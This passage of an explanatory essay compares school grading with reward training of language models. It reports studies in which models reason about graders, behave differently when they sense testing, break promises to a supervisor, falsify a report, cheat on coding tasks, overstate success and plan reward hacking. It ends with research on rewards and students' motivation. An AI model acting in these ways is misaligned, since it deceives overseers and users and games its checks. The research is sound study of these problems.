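| Reporting on an impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% | – | – |

In the first row, the model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they cannot yet tell which. Reasoning about oversight is rare in ordinary use, and they confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of conversations with OpenAI's coding agent and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns.

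A model can also recognise that it is being graded without saying so in its written reasoning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) summarises findings that Anthropic published about its own models. In about 5% of the training attempts that Anthropic sampled from Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness that did not appear in the written reasoning, even where the prompt did not mention grading. When Anthropic suppressed the internal pattern associated with graders in Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell, so the pattern had been helping it earn reward.

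Language models probably have some idea of being graded before reward training begins. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared successive versions of Olmo, an openly documented model. They found that awareness of being tested was already present in the base model, grew during training by imitation and then held steady. A comment on a forum post about Højmark's paper suggests that the idea comes from human writing, which associates instructions such as "solve this maths problem" with school and grades. A comment on *RL Creates Split Personas* adds that clever people sitting exams also think about what earns marks, so some of this is to be expected. If these guesses are right, language models resemble graded students partly because their training data includes so much writing by and about such students.

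### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can reason about a grader without acting on that reasoning, just as a student can wonder what the examiner wants and then write what she herself thinks. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what the models believed about the grader and measured whether their behaviour changed as well.

The researchers wrote thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and training manuals, in which a grader preferred one thing and another authority preferred the opposite. They did not state the grader's preference in the prompt because a model may recognise that as a test. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the two preferences swapped. The documents described only what each side preferred and never showed an AI obeying either side, so the model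 had no behaviour to copy.

The design depends on the conflict between the two authorities. In an earlier version, the documents gave only one side's preference, and models assumed that everyone else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's favourite style might have been trying to please the user.

The first experiments used harmless choices in Python code, such as single or double quotation marks. These experiments set the grader's preference against that of users or OpenAI's leadership, or against an invented European law. Across four saved versions of o3 and 14 sets of coding tasks, the model followed the grader's preference more often as reward training went on. Its choices changed little when the conflict was between two other authorities, such as users and the leadership, so it was not just becoming more responsive to documents in general.

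The researchers then tested the model's honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise, with each figure based on about 300 attempts.

| What the documents said | Earlier version of o3 | Later version of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
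| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |

Swapping the beliefs changed the rate at which the earlier version broke the promise by 16 percentage points, and the later version's rate by 78. Odds are a fairer comparison here because rates near 0% or 100% have little room to move. The swap multiplied the odds of breaking the promise by about 2 for the earlier version and about 68 for the later one. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

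The later version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before it read any of the documents, so the set that left the rate at 87% did not make an honest model dishonest. Most of the effect came from the other set, which lowered the rate to 9% by convincing the model that the grader valued honesty.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on coding tasks. On one choice of coding style, this training raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the models had apparently learned something broader than the methods themselves.

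The o3 results come from a single training run, and the tasks were short. The versions tested had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the product that people used. The method also measures a model by retraining it, which could have had side effects that nobody checked for. But flaws in the documents would have affected the earlier and later versions alike, so the growth over training is the most convincing part of the evidence.

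Two smaller pieces of work suggest the same thing. According to the summary of a talk by Hobbhahn (2025), *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, removing a model's awareness of being tested makes covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding it makes such behaviour rarer. This resembles what can happen when a teacher leaves the exam room. In *Steering towards “automated grading” degrades alignment*, a 2026 post, researchers adjusted the internal activity of Qwen3.6-27B so that it leaned towards expecting a program, rather than a person, to grade its answer. This changed how much it lied, cheated and chose violent actions. The researchers are fairly confident in the result but unsure how to interpret it.

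### Old habits or a search for marks

Some apparent reward-seeking may be habit. The 2026 post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* distinguishes reflexes that were rewarded in training from flexible pursuit of whatever is rewarded now. Two students might both underline every heading, one out of habit because a former teacher gave marks for it, and the other to get marks now. If a new teacher asks them to stop, the student who wants marks will stop, while the other will carry on out of habit.

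The post's author finds that many everyday annoyances with AI models look like the first student's behaviour. Claude Opus, for instance, would readily agree that the user disliked it overstating success, and then do it again. A model skilfully trying to please would have stopped. METR found that o3 usually still planned to cheat after being asked not to "reward hack". This could be a similar reflex, though a model that thought the request would not affect its score might do the same.

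In the discussion below the post, a critic pointed to Højmark's results, and the author replied that they already accepted that a model adapts to what it believes a grader wants. The remaining dispute was over how much of models' everyday behaviour this explains. Another participant suggested that it depends on the grader. A model that can guess exactly what earns the reward may focus entirely on that, but when the grading covers many things at once, the easiest way to score well may be to do what the user asked.

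The evidence supports Turner's account of the mechanism. The same reward can strengthen a habit, an interest in the task or attention to the grader, and the update rule alone doesn't determine which. But the evidence counts against his original expectation that thoughts about reward would play only a minor role, since in o3 they increased during ordinary training and came to influence what the model did.

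It does not show that any model wants reward as an end in itself. Under Turner's strict test for that, a model from ordinary reward training would have to choose getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward, in more than 70% of cases across varied tasks, and would also have to interfere with the reward signal. The o3 experiment tested neither condition, because the model broke its promise in order to complete the work. Højmark and colleagues say that their measure cannot distinguish a model that values the grader's approval from one that uses it to get something else. Cotra's argument depends only on the behaviour, and the evidence for that is now fairly good, at least for models trained heavily on coding tasks.

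### What grades do to students' interest

Some of the best-known effects of grading are on motivation. In an experiment reported in *Enhancing and Undermining Intrinsic Motivation* (1988), the Israeli psychologist Ruth Butler gave puzzles and creative tasks to pupils aged about 11, chosen from the top and bottom of their classes. After the first session, some received a written comment on their work, some a grade, and some both. The pupils who got only comments did about a third better in the next session and stayed at that level. The pupils who got grades, with or without comments, had no lasting gain. Grades also reduced interest among the weaker pupils, while the stronger ones stayed interested in every group.

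Surprisingly, adding a grade cancelled the benefit of the comment. Butler argued that this happened because grades turn pupils' attention from the task to how they compare with others. The tasks were short and not part of the school curriculum, so the result may not fully apply to a year of ordinary lessons.

Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan looked at rewards more widely in a 1999 meta-analysis of 128 experiments. The usual test was whether people continued an activity in their free time once the rewards stopped. Rewards for doing well reduced this free-time activity by 0.28 standard deviations, which puts the average rewarded person at about the 39th percentile of unrewarded people. Rewards for merely taking part reduced it by 0.40. Praise and other positive feedback increased it by 0.33, though less reliably in children.

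*The Myth Continues*, a 2001 meta-analysis by Judy Cameron, Katherine Banko and David Pierce, disputed the general conclusion. It found that rewards made people more willing to continue dull tasks. On interesting tasks, rewards reduced interest when they were tangible, expected and only loosely tied to performance. When rewards depended closely on performance, interest held steady or rose. Both sides therefore agree that some rewards reduce interest in enjoyable activities, but they disagree about how often this matters. Most of the experiments used money or prizes, so they are weaker evidence about grades than Butler's experiment is.

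Very little of this applies to AI training. Feedback that carries more information than a bare score does work better, as when a stronger model scores every token. But adding a pass-or-fail reward does not stop the model from learning from the more detailed feedback, which is the kind of interference Butler found in students. A weak pupil may also give up after a run of bad grades, whereas a model whose answers to a question all fail keeps the same parameters, so those failures do not affect how it answers the next question.

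The loss of interest has no known equivalent in language models. When training ends and the rewards stop, the model's parameters stay as they are, and it goes on doing what it learned. The nearest thing is a model that behaves worse when its input suggests that nobody is scoring it, which from outside can look like a student who stops reading once the course is over. But Deci and his colleagues measured a decline in an interest that people had before the rewards began, and nobody has shown that a language model has such an interest.

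| Feature of grading | Counterpart in training | How well it matches |
|---|---|---|
| A mark stands in for understanding | A reward stands in for the purpose of the task | Closely |
| The mark comes late and says little | One score covers a whole attempt | Closely, though a student can reread the work and ask why |
| Relative marking, partial credit and penalties for guessing | Group-relative scores, partial rewards and a cost for wrong answers | Closely, as arithmetic |
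| Students learn what a marker likes | Models drift towards whatever their grader favours | Closely |
| Students know that somebody will mark their work | Some models infer that something is scoring them | Partly; it varies with the model and the task |
| Students may want good marks | Some models follow what they believe the grader rewards | Disputed; the behaviour is clearer than the motive |
| Marks tell other people what a student can do | Tests after training, which do not change the model | Poorly, because rewards do not do this job |
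| Comments help more than grades, and a grade can cancel their benefit | Detailed scores carry more information than one result | The first half only |
| Bad grades can discourage weak pupils | When every attempt fails, the parameters do not change | No match |
| Rewards can reduce interest in an activity | None known | No match |
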